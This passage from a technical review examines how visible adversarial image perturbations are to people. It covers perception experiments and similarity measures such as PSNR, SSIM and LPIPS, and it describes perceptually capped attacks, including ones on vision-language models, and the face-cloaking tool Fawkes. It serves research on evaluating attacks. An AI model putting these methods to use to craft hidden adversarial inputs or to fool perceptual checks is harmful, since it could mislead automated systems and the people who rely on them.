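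- **Size on the screen.** If a 224-pixel photograph fills much of the screen, each pixel becomes a visible square. On a phone, the same noise may be too fine to see.
- **What the pictures show.** Bird photographs often have plain sky or a blurred background, where noise is easier to see.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends partly on how large the image appears to them, which a bound in steps of 1/255 does not take into account. People with normal eyesight can distinguish detail down to about 60 pixels per degree of their field of view. In a laboratory experiment described below, a 256-pixel image covered 14.2 degrees, or about 18 pixels per degree, so single pixels were easily large enough for viewers to distinguish. Viewed from four times as far away, the same image would have 72 pixels per degree, and the finest noise would blur into grey.

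Researchers could settle most of these questions with a single experiment. They would have to show the same people perturbations of a fixed size, made by several attacks on the same photographs. Half the images would have to be unaltered, and no photograph could appear twice.

### Why smooth areas reveal noise

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern than on a plain surface. Vision scientists call this contrast masking. Nerve cells in the visual system respond to local differences in brightness, and they respond less to an added difference where the existing differences are already large. Masking is strongest when the two patterns have details of similar size and run in the same direction.

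Suppose an attacker moves every value in a photograph by 4 steps, up or down at random. In a clear sky, neighbouring values may vary with a standard deviation of only 1 step. The perturbation raises this to

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ steps},$$

so the sky becomes four times as rough. In grass, where the values may vary by 30 steps, the same perturbation raises the variation to √(30² + 4²) ≈ 30.3 steps, an increase of less than 1%. Both areas use the same budget, but a viewer is far more likely to notice the sky.

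An infinity-norm bound encourages attackers to use the budget everywhere, including in smooth areas. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) instead confines the changes to areas with high entropy, where pixel values are varied and hard to predict. The paper tested how 35 people perceived 80 photographs, each in its original version, a version altered by an ordinary attack, and a version altered by the confined attack. It set the bound to the full pixel range so that both attacks could reach 99% certainty for the chosen class. The test therefore compares two ways of distributing the changes and can't show at what bound people notice them.

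Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that their attacks took advantage of dark regions, where a small perturbation can look larger. This is because the same change in pixel value causes a larger percentage change in light when the pixel is dark. On a standard screen, raising a grey value from 20 to 24 increases the light by about 30%, while raising it from 200 to 204 increases it by less than 5%. In a bright room the difference is smaller, because reflected light covers up the darkest shades.

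All of these tests used still images. In the altered videos for Qwen3-VL, the noise appeared for about a thirtieth of a second and then vanished for half a second. People have little time to see such a short flash, but they are good at noticing sudden changes, and the unaltered frames before and after it provide a comparison in exactly the same place. We can't tell which effect would be stronger from people's failure to notice 1/255 in a still photograph of a bird.

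### Recognising the source object

People can still identify an object when the perturbation is well above the size at which they can see it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at handwritten digits with some of the pixels strongly altered. When up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed (a 0-norm measure), people identified 90% of the digits correctly, slightly less than for unaltered ones. Above that, they identified 71% correctly.

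*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people made relatively few errors when identifying single photographs altered at a bound of 16/255. A perturbation can therefore be plainly visible and still leave the object recognisable. Gaziv and colleagues used robust classifiers to make perturbations that did change what people recognised, but those perturbations were larger.

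### Perturbations that influence judgement

The first experiments on influence used large perturbations and very short viewing times. Elsayed and colleagues optimised perturbations on ten classifiers at once, with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs everything away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

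Elsayed and colleagues chose a bound of 32/255 because it was large enough to notice. Any noise of that size might cause mistakes in a glimpse this short, so as a control they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The inverted perturbation has the same amount of noise but is no longer aligned with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

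People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The experiment used three pairs of categories, and some people were tested on more than one pair. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and category pair.

In another condition, both answer options were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane, perturbed within a bound of 40/255 so that a network would classify it as a dog, and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's category significantly more than half the time in all three groups. A perturbation that only degraded the image should not favour either option.

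When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people who could look as long as they liked, the error rate was still higher with the perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped version of it (8.9%). But they concede that a perturbation of this size may simply hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

They therefore designed three further experiments with bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing experiment, the photograph showed neither of the two categories being tested. Someone might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and one towards "truck". In some blocks the question was which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked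 more like a truck. A person who always picked the noisier image would give the same answer to both questions and so score 50%.

At 2/255, people chose the version that the attack predicted in 52% of trials. A neural network not used to make the images did so in 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the bound. Averaged over all four bounds, it was 3 to 7 percentage points above chance in the three experiments, based on the confidence intervals.

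Veerabadran and colleagues also report the effect at 2/255 as a Cohen's d of about 0.2, meaning that the average shift was a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. That standard deviation is mostly due to the short test rather than to differences between people. Each person judged 96 pairs, or about 24 per bound if the bounds were equally common. With 24 choices, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a shift of 2 points that was identical in everyone would give a d of 0.2.

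The influence at 2/255 is real but tiny. It appeared only when nothing in the photograph itself helped answer the question, and nobody mistook the omelette for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that even a weak effect could matter if applied to very large numbers of people, though they didn't test whether it changes any practical decision.

The experiments don't establish whether the perturbation influenced people without their noticing it, because Veerabadran and colleagues never asked participants whether they could see it. In a control experiment, people judged the altered images to be more distorted than images with a mirrored perturbation, so at least some of the changes were visible. But visibility doesn't seem to have driven the choices. Using a similarity measure, the researchers found no sign that the perturbations that stood out most, such as textures in a plain sky, were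 more effective than the others. The detection results at 2/255 make unnoticed influence plausible, but they come from different people looking at different images.

At 16/255, people preferred images made with transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other, to images made with convolutional networks. The perturbations from transformers followed the edges in the photographs more closely. Many vision-language models use transformers as encoders, so attacks on them might affect people somewhat more than older attacks on classifiers did. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of attack at the bounds of interest here.

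Stronger claims call for caution. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often guess which label a network gave to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) then found that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, based on colour or other superficial features and on the few answers available. Agreement dropped to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Most of these images were synthetic or heavily altered, so the dispute doesn't bear directly on small perturbations, but it does show how easily a forced-choice design can produce apparent agreement between people and networks.

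### Changing the brain's representation

A few researchers have tried something close to a representation-targeted attack on a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. Since they couldn't compute gradients through the monkey's brain, they trained a network to predict its responses and used that network to optimise the perturbations. They showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds and retrained the network on the new recordings, repeating this over six days.

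Guo and colleagues bounded the 2-norm of the perturbation. On a 224-pixel image, a 2-norm of 1 typically changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step. The recording sites already responded to perturbations of that size, which Guo and colleagues describe as barely noticeable to people. At a 2-norm of about 4 (2.6 steps), a picture from a category that a site hardly responds to produced as strong a response as one from the site's preferred category. At 10 (6.6 steps), the response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, although the altered picture usually didn't look like anything from that category.

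Individual sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network and about as sensitive as units in an adversarially trained one. The predictions were imperfect, so a better attack could only make the brain look more vulnerable. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies targeted perturbations to models of human brain scans and keeps most of them below the level at which people detected noise in a pilot test.

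A perturbation that people barely notice can thus change part of a brain's representation. But Guo and colleagues changed the response of one site at a time, and recognising an object involves many sites. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen, so we can't tell from the recordings whether it saw anything other than the original picture.

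## How well do image-similarity measures predict what people see?

Experiments with people take time and money, so most papers on attacks estimate visibility with a formula that compares the altered image with the original. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. Many papers also report measures designed to agree better with people's judgments.

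### Four common measures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes. For an image with n colour values,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2 = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}.$$

Its square root is a typical change per value. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. If colour values run from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

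so halving the typical change adds 6 decibels.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows, for instance 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. For one window, Sen and colleagues give the formula as

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

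Here μ is the mean value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance between the original and altered windows. The constants keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares what its layers compute. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it after finding that such activations agree with people's judgements far better than SSIM does. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simplified version:

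$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{p}\big\|\hat g_{l,p}(x)-\hat g_{l,p}(x')\big\|_2^2}.$$

The vector ĝ holds the activations at position p of layer l, scaled to length 1, and the layer has w × h positions. The original version also multiplies the activations by weights learned from human judgements. With the five AlexNet layers that Laidlaw and colleagues compare, the distance can't exceed about 3.2.

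| Measure | Identical images | More similar images have |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 | a lower value |
| PSNR | infinite | a higher value |
| SSIM | 1 | a higher value |
| LPIPS | 0 | a lower value |

### What PSNR adds to ε

If no colour value changes by more than k steps, the mean squared error is at most (k/255)². This gives a lowest possible PSNR:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} \;\ge\; 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{k^2} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{k}.$$

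An attack reaches this minimum only if it moves every value by the full k steps. The last column below shows the PSNR of a less extreme perturbation, in which every whole number of steps from −k to k is equally common.

| Bound | Lowest possible PSNR | PSNR of evenly spread noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48.1 dB | 49.9 dB |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 45.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 39.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 34.3 dB |
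| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 28.6 dB |

In the comparison of AttackVLM, M-Attack and SGHA-Attack on commercial models, the PSNR was 33.7 to 34.3 decibels at 8/255 and 28.7 to 28.8 at 16/255. A reader who knew only the bound could have used the last column to predict all six values to within about 0.6 decibels. A PSNR reported with ε therefore adds little evidence that a perturbation is hard to see. Most people detected the altered bird photographs at a bound of 4/255, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 36 decibels.

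PSNR is more informative for attacks that use an unusual share of their budget. An attack that changes few values, or changes most of them only slightly, has a PSNR well above the minimum for its ε. But the root-mean-square change, 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20) steps, gives the same information in the same unit as ε.

### Invisible changes with large norms, and the reverse

A norm is not a good definition of visibility, because some invisible changes have large norms and some changes with small norms are visible.

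If a 224×224 photograph with a black left half and a white right half is shifted sideways by one pixel, one column of 224 pixels changes from black to white or from white to black. The infinity norm of the change is 1, the largest possible. Its 2-norm is √672 ≈ 25.9, which is more than the 24.3 that a perturbation with an infinity norm of at most 16/255 can reach on an image of this size. Someone who saw the two pictures separately would almost certainly not notice the shift.

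Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight rotations and translations. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32-pixel-wide animal pictures that had been slightly rotated and shifted but still looked much like the originals. The changes had 2-norms of at least 15.83, about nine times the largest 2-norm that a bound of 8/255 allows at that size. SSIM doesn't solve this problem, since one of the pictures scored only 0.36.

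The opposite error is to score two perturbations the same when one is easier to see. Suppose a photograph is half clear sky and half grass, and an attacker adds random noise of 4 steps to one half. Every pixel norm and the PSNR (39.1 decibels) are the same for either half, but the noise is easier to see in the sky because the grass masks it.

SSIM distinguishes noise in a clear sky from noise in grass. If neighbouring values vary by 1 step in the sky and 30 in the grass, SSIM with its usual constants is about 0.79 for a noisy window of sky and 0.99 for a noisy window of grass. LPIPS probably distinguishes them too, because grass produces strong activations, which a little noise hardly changes in relative terms, while a clear sky produces weak ones.

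But averaging can hide the difference again. If sky made up only 5% of the photograph and the noise covered everything, the average SSIM would be 0.98, but a viewer who looked at the sky could still see the noise.

Sharif and colleagues tested how much the arrangement of a perturbation affects what people see when its norm is fixed. They altered CIFAR-10 thumbnails to fool a robust classifier, using an infinity norm of 0.1, or 25.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. After each iteration of the attack, they adjusted the image to raise its SSIM in one set and lower it in the other. Separate groups of people then chose one of ten labels for each picture. They correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered pictures, 79% of those with raised SSIM and 36% of those with lowered SSIM. In a similar test with a fixed 2-norm of 6, the figures were 93%, 89% and 57%.

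This is strong evidence that perturbations with equal norms can look very different to people. It is weaker evidence about the small bounds used against vision-language models, because a 2-norm of 6 on such a thumbnail is a typical change of about 28 steps. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also measured what people recognise in an image, and changing that takes a much larger perturbation than people need to notice a difference.

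The infinity norm has some merit as a safeguard against changing what a picture shows. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) looked for the nearest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. Under the 0-norm, 1-norm and 2-norm, some of these pairs were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The infinity-norm distance between different digits was at or near its maximum of 1, because moving a pen stroke turns white pixels black. A small infinity-norm bound rules out that kind of change, though it doesn't make noise invisible.

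SSIM can also be high for images with different content. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between two pictures of different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

### Measuring perturbations people can just see

A measure that captured visibility would have the same value for all perturbations that people can only just see. Sen and colleagues tested this with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide. Participants on Mechanical Turk pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation in steps, could go back to the original, and stopped when they first noticed a change.

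Sen and colleagues perturbed each photograph in ten ways. Two of the perturbations were adversarial, one made with the fast gradient sign method and the other with projected gradient descent. The other eight moved chosen values by equal amounts towards the middle of the range. They kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

No measure had a constant value at the point where people noticed the change. The table shows the median values at that point, with the norms on a 0 to 255 scale.

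| Photograph and measure | One perturbation | Another perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, infinity norm | 8 × 12 pixel rectangle: 35 | 101 × 101 pixel rectangle: 12 |
| Panda, 1-norm | gradient-sign noise: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw, 2-norm | projected-gradient noise: 1,049 | all values towards mid-grey: 4,402 |
| Macaw, distance in Inception V3 | projected-gradient noise: 13.6 | 288 scattered red values: 1.8 |

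The two 2-norms correspond to typical changes of 2.0 and 8.5 steps in each of the macaw's 268,203 colour values. So people noticed adversarial noise at about a quarter of the size at which they noticed a general shift towards grey. This greater sensitivity to adversarial noise may be specific to people who can flip back to the original image.

No pixel norm can fully predict what people see, because norms ignore where in an image the changes are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. When the values changed by the same number of steps, every pixel norm was identical in the two cases. But people look at eyes, and they noticed the change there at a median of 37 steps, compared with 62 for the scattered change.

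SSIM and earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's, also failed the test. Sen and colleagues then compared how much the measures varied and found that the pixel 3-norm varied least. This ranking is doubtful because they compared standard deviations after dividing each distance by the photograph's distance from a completely black image.

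Squaring a measure can lower its standard deviation without changing how it ranks images. Suppose two just-noticeable images are at 2% and 8% of the distance to black, so the standard deviation is 3%. Squaring the measure changes the values to 0.04% and 0.64% and the standard deviation to 0.3%. The squared measure looks ten times better, although it ranks every pair of images as before. The finding that all the measures fail is therefore sounder than the finding that the 3-norm succeeds. With three photographs, it would also be risky to rely much on the 3-norm.

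### Rating perturbations from invisible to annoying

The measures seem to predict what people see much better when researchers compare weak perturbations with strong ones. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths each to twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image next to its original and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

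The researchers compared the average ratings with fifteen similarity measures and three norms. The linear correlation, computed after fitting a curve, measures how closely the predicted ratings match the real ones. The rank correlation depends only on whether the measure puts the images in the right order. The researchers did not test LPIPS or any other neural measure.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
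|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| 2-norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| 0-norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that the similarity measures are a solid alternative. The case against the infinity norm is clear, but by rank correlation the 2-norm beat SSIM and every other measure except MAD and PSNR. Because all the images had the same size, PSNR was the 2-norm on a different scale, so the two have the same rank correlation. PSNR's higher linear correlation must come from the shape of its curve.

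The infinity norm probably predicted visibility poorly because the six attacks distribute their changes differently, as gradient-sign noise and L-BFGS perturbations did in Luo and colleagues' comparison. It might predict visibility much better within a single attack.

Another reason the correlations are high is that Fezza and colleagues chose perturbation strengths ranging from invisible to highly annoying, and any measure that grows with the perturbation will separate those extremes. A correlation over the whole range doesn't show whether a measure can distinguish a barely visible perturbation from an invisible one, which is what matters for an attack at 2/255 or 4/255.

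Laidlaw and colleagues included a neural measure and used a task closer to the threshold of visibility. People saw an original ImageNet photograph and an altered version in random order, for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and said whether the two were the same. The seven kinds of attack, each tested at three bounds, included some that recolour an image or bend it slightly. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. For infinity-norm attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, people answered "different" for 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs, compared with 4.1% for identical pairs.

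LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated more strongly with the share of "different" answers (0.94) than the 2-norm or SSIM did. Even a network with random weights did better than the 2-norm. This is a little surprising, because Zhang, Isola and colleagues had found that untrained networks match people's judgments much less closely than trained ones do.

### Why a neural measure can fail one test and pass another

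Sen and colleagues found that a neural measure failed to predict what people see, and a year later Laidlaw and colleagues found that a different one, LPIPS, predicted it very well. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that their adversarial perturbations attacked. Those perturbations change that layer by design, so the large distance of 13.6 is unsurprising. LPIPS compares several layers, including early ones that respond to edges and textures, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed it with a network other than the one under attack.

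The tests also checked different properties. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and checked whether the measure stayed constant too, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues let visibility vary and checked whether the measure rose with it. A measure could pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose its value at the point where people start to notice a perturbation is 2 for one kind and 14 for another, but it rises steadily with the strength of each. It would then correlate with visibility across a mixture of weak and strong perturbations, although no single value marked that point for both kinds.

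Averaging matters as well. The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, one for each combination of attack and bound, with roughly 130 pairs behind each. Suppose the measure's value for a single pair consists of a part that follows the visibility of the attack, with variance B, and an unrelated error with variance W. For averages over m pairs, the correlation is

$$r_m = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B + W/m}}.$$

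If all the error is of this kind, an r of 0.94 with m = 133 means that W is about 17 times B, and the correlation for single pairs would be only 0.23. This is the extreme case, because errors that affect a whole type of attack don't average out, and the more of the error they make up, the higher the correlation for single pairs. Even so, LPIPS could rank attacks well and still be poor at predicting which particular photographs people will notice have been altered.

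Researchers can compare two attacks using a similarity measure's averages across images. But the measure must be accurate on single images to support a claim that a given image will pass unnoticed, or to be useful in a defence that screens images one by one.

### Can a small perturbation deceive the measure?

LPIPS measures the distance between a neural network's representations of two images. Small perturbations can change such representations a lot, and there is no reason to expect the network LPIPS uses to be an exception. LPIPS can therefore report a large difference when people can't see one, or a small difference when they can.

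The results for Inception V3 illustrate the first error. When the macaw's perturbation was just visible, the distance was more than seven times as large for adversarial noise as for scattered red dots. An attacker could also target the measure's network directly to inflate a score. LPIPS with AlexNet should be harder to inflate than a measure that uses only the last layer, because all five layers it uses are convolutional. Sabour and colleagues changed the activations of early convolutional layers much less than those of late layers. However, their attack was only a related one, and their results don't establish a limit on how far LPIPS can be wrong.

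An attacker is more likely to want the opposite error, a visible change with a low score. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the LPIPS distance below a bound. The table shows how often people called the images different.

| LPIPS bound | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
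| 1 | 25% | 45% |

People noticed the Lagrangian attack two to three times as often at the two smaller bounds and nearly twice as often at the largest. It may have made changes that people see but that barely affect AlexNet's activations. Its average distance may also have been larger, since the bound only sets a maximum. Comparing the attacks' average distances would help decide between these explanations. Either way, an LPIPS bound alone isn't enough to predict how many people will notice the changes.

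A network whose output changes only gradually would limit both errors. If ψ is the network's representation, d(x, x′) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖₂ is the measure, and a change to the input can move ψ by at most L times the 2-norm of that change, then

$$\big|\,d(x+\delta,\,x') - d(x,\,x')\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

*LipSim* (2023) presents a similarity measure with provable robustness. The guarantee is useful here only if it holds for large enough perturbations. A bound of 4/255 on a 224×224 image allows a 2-norm of up to 6.1, so a guarantee that held only up to 1, for example, would be much too small. Proving that the score is stable also doesn't show that it agrees with what people see.

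A simpler precaution is to compute the measure with a network that was not used to make the perturbation, and to report more than one measure. This makes accidental errors less likely, but an attacker who knows which measures will be used can optimise against all of them.

### Newer measures

Image-similarity measures have improved substantially since LPIPS on ordinary distortions. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) describes DISTS, which builds on LPIPS by also comparing texture, using features averaged over space. Two patches of grass can then count as similar even if their blades are in different places. *JLD* (2026) compares DISTS and its own new measure with older ones on 65 photographs, each with 125 distorted versions. It tests whether each measure ranks every pair of versions of the same photograph in the same order as people's ratings.

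JLD matched people's judgments in 93.3% of cases, DISTS in 93.0%, LPIPS (computed with the VGG network) in 82.9%, PSNR in 81.2% and SSIM in 78.4%. Authors who report SSIM and LPIPS as evidence of invisibility could therefore use better measures.

It's less clear whether the newer measures would do as well on adversarial perturbations. The test left out 23% of the possible pairs because people's ratings were too similar to show a reliable preference, and those are the pairs where a measure has to make fine distinctions. Choosing the better of two distorted pictures is also a different task from noticing that a picture has changed.

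In the choice task, people can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to pay attention to. Zhang, Isola and colleagues saw this as a weakness, so they added a same-or-different task, which has a correct answer. But they collected only 28,800 same-or-different judgements, three for each pair of 64-pixel patches, compared with 484,000 choices. LPIPS has less of an advantage on the same-or-different judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports a measure that needs no training data and was only 5.8% behind LPIPS in one comparison.

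Newer same-or-different data have been slow to appear. *LipSim* used only the choices from NIGHT, a more recent collection, because NIGHT's creators hadn't released its same-or-different judgements.

### What would support the word "imperceptible"

Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers combine similarity measures with tests on people until better measures exist. For a claim about an attack at a given bound, a paper would need to report at least the following:

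- the norm, ε and the typical change in steps, all measured on the saved file that the model receives
- a test on people with images from that attack, including the ones that fooled the model and some with smooth areas
- whether people saw the original, what they knew about the perturbation, how long they could look, and how large the image appeared to them
- the hit rate together with the false-alarm rate on unaltered images, and the number of people and images
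- results for individual photographs, since an average can hide a few that almost everyone notices.

The number of judgements matters more than usual because the claim is that an effect is absent. Suppose people try to pick the altered image out of two and are right half the time. After 100 independent judgements, the true rate could still be 60%, and after 1,000 it could be 53%. So a small study that finds no significant difference can't support the claim. Several judgements from the same person aren't fully independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

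Researchers can still use similarity scores to choose between versions of an attack, so that they only need to test the best one on people. Predicting visibility from a score requires first measuring how often people notice perturbations of the same kind at different scores.

Borji questions whether attackers need invisible changes, since nobody checks most of the images that automated systems process. For an attack on such a system, a paper can report ε and the success rate without calling the perturbation "imperceptible".

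## Should visibility be limited by something other than a pixel norm?

An attacker can limit a similarity measure such as SSIM or LPIPS during the optimisation, instead of bounding every colour value by ε and reporting the measure afterwards. Single colour values can then move as far as that limit allows. Fawkes and Glaze, two tools that people apply to their own pictures before posting them, work this way.

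### Optimising under a perceptual cap

Let d be the distance given by the measure and ρ the cap. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\varphi(x+\delta),\, \varphi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) \le \rho.$$

Clipping can't enforce this cap, because how far one value may move depends on what its neighbours do.

The usual solution is a penalty that starts at the cap:

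$$D\big(\varphi(x+\delta),\, \varphi(x_t)\big) + \lambda \max\big(d(x,\, x+\delta) - \rho,\; 0\big).$$

The second term is zero inside the cap, but the image can end up outside the cap if λ is too small. In their Lagrangian attack on classifiers, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start with λ = 0.01 and multiply it by ten whenever a round of optimisation ends outside the cap, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside, they project it back to within the cap.

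Their other attack, perceptual PGD, projects after every step. It also chooses the step differently. If g is the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise and J contains the derivatives of the features that LPIPS compares, the best small step is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g.$$

Suppose an image could change in only two directions, both equally useful for fooling the classifier, and LPIPS were ten times as sensitive to the second. The formula would move the image 100 times as far in the first direction. Inverting JᵀJ for a real network takes too much computation, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

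The projection uses Newton's method. It uses the slope of d to estimate how far the image has to move to reach the cap, moves it that far and a little further, and checks again. Two or three repetitions are usually enough. In total, each attack step takes about ten times as much computation as a step of ordinary projected gradient descent.

The choice of network for LPIPS matters even more when the attack targets a representation. If LPIPS uses the attacked encoder and compares the layer the attack tries to match, lowering the attack loss requires a large change in the same activations that the cap holds nearly fixed, so a tight cap makes the attack impossible. LPIPS therefore has to use a different network, and if the two networks respond similarly to images, the cap will probably still weaken the attack somewhat.

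Optimising against a measure also reveals its weaknesses. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS to the same attack as a penalty without a threshold. All three versions fooled the classifier every time. The researchers compared selected pictures by eye. In these, the PSNR version left obvious noise, and the SSIM version concentrated noise along the picture's four edges, probably because fewer of SSIM's windows cover the pixels there. The LPIPS version made larger but smoother changes that looked somewhat like different lighting.

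A person can also judge visibility directly, without a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), an evolutionary search generates a small set of altered images, a person picks those that look most like the original, and the search generates the next set from those. The method needs only the classifier's labels and the person's ranking. About ten rounds of questions were enough to find a misclassified image, but the images were handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 thumbnails, and any wrong label counted. Moving a whole representation towards a target takes hundreds of steps even with gradients, so a person would have to answer far more questions.

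### Fawkes: altering faces

Companies can train facial recognition models on photographs that people post online. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that alters the photographs first, so that a model trained on them associates a person's name with somebody else's features. The tool thus corrupts a future model's training rather than attacking a finished model. When a camera later supplies an unaltered photograph of that person, its features are far from the ones the model learned for that name, so the model picks another name.

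Fawkes first searches a public collection for a person whose features are very different from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs with a photograph of that person and minimises

$$\big\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x_t)\big\|_2 + \lambda \max\big(\mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\, x+\delta) - \rho,\; 0\big),$$

with ρ = 0.007. DSSIM turns SSIM into a distance, usually as (1 − SSIM)/2, in which case the budget requires an SSIM of at least 0.986. The perturbations had an average 2-norm of 5.44. On a 224-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of 3.6 steps per colour value, hardly less than a bound of 4/255 would allow. The budget restricts where the changes go more than how large they are on average.

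When Fawkes and the recogniser used the same feature extractor, the recogniser never identified the person. With different extractors, the perturbations were less effective. Shan and colleagues fixed this by computing them on an adversarially trained extractor, which raised protection to at least 95% in every combination they tested. They also tried three commercial services, using 50 photographs of one researcher for training and 32 unaltered ones for testing. The table gives the share of test photographs that each service failed to recognise.

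| Service | Unaltered training photos | Fawkes, ordinary extractor | Fawkes, robust extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results show that the method can work on real services, though one face is a very small sample.

The protection depends on the user controlling nearly all the pictures. Once more than 15% of the training photographs were unaltered, for example because friends had posted them, protection fell below 39%. It also fell to 64% against a recogniser that was much more robust than the extractor Fawkes used. Raising the DSSIM budget above 0.01 restored it to 100% but made the changes more visible. In a separate test, *Privacy protection based on mask template* (2022) found that one recogniser stayed above 90% accuracy at every budget below 0.018, which is more than twice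 the original budget. A budget that is sufficient against one recogniser may therefore be too small against another.

Shan and colleagues call a perturbation with a DSSIM budget of 0.007 barely detectable to the naked eye. *Oriole* (2021), a paper on defeating Fawkes, disputes this for large photographs. It reports that the same budget produced plainly visible changes in 54 pictures of more than three million pixels each. Its example shows wrinkles, shadows and purple spots on a boy's face. A likely reason is that recognisers shrink photographs before processing them. Shrinking a large picture would average out fine noise, so the optimiser would have to make broad, smooth changes, which SSIM barely registers because it compares small windows. If so, a DSSIM budget, like ε, has to be tested on viewers again when the image size changes.

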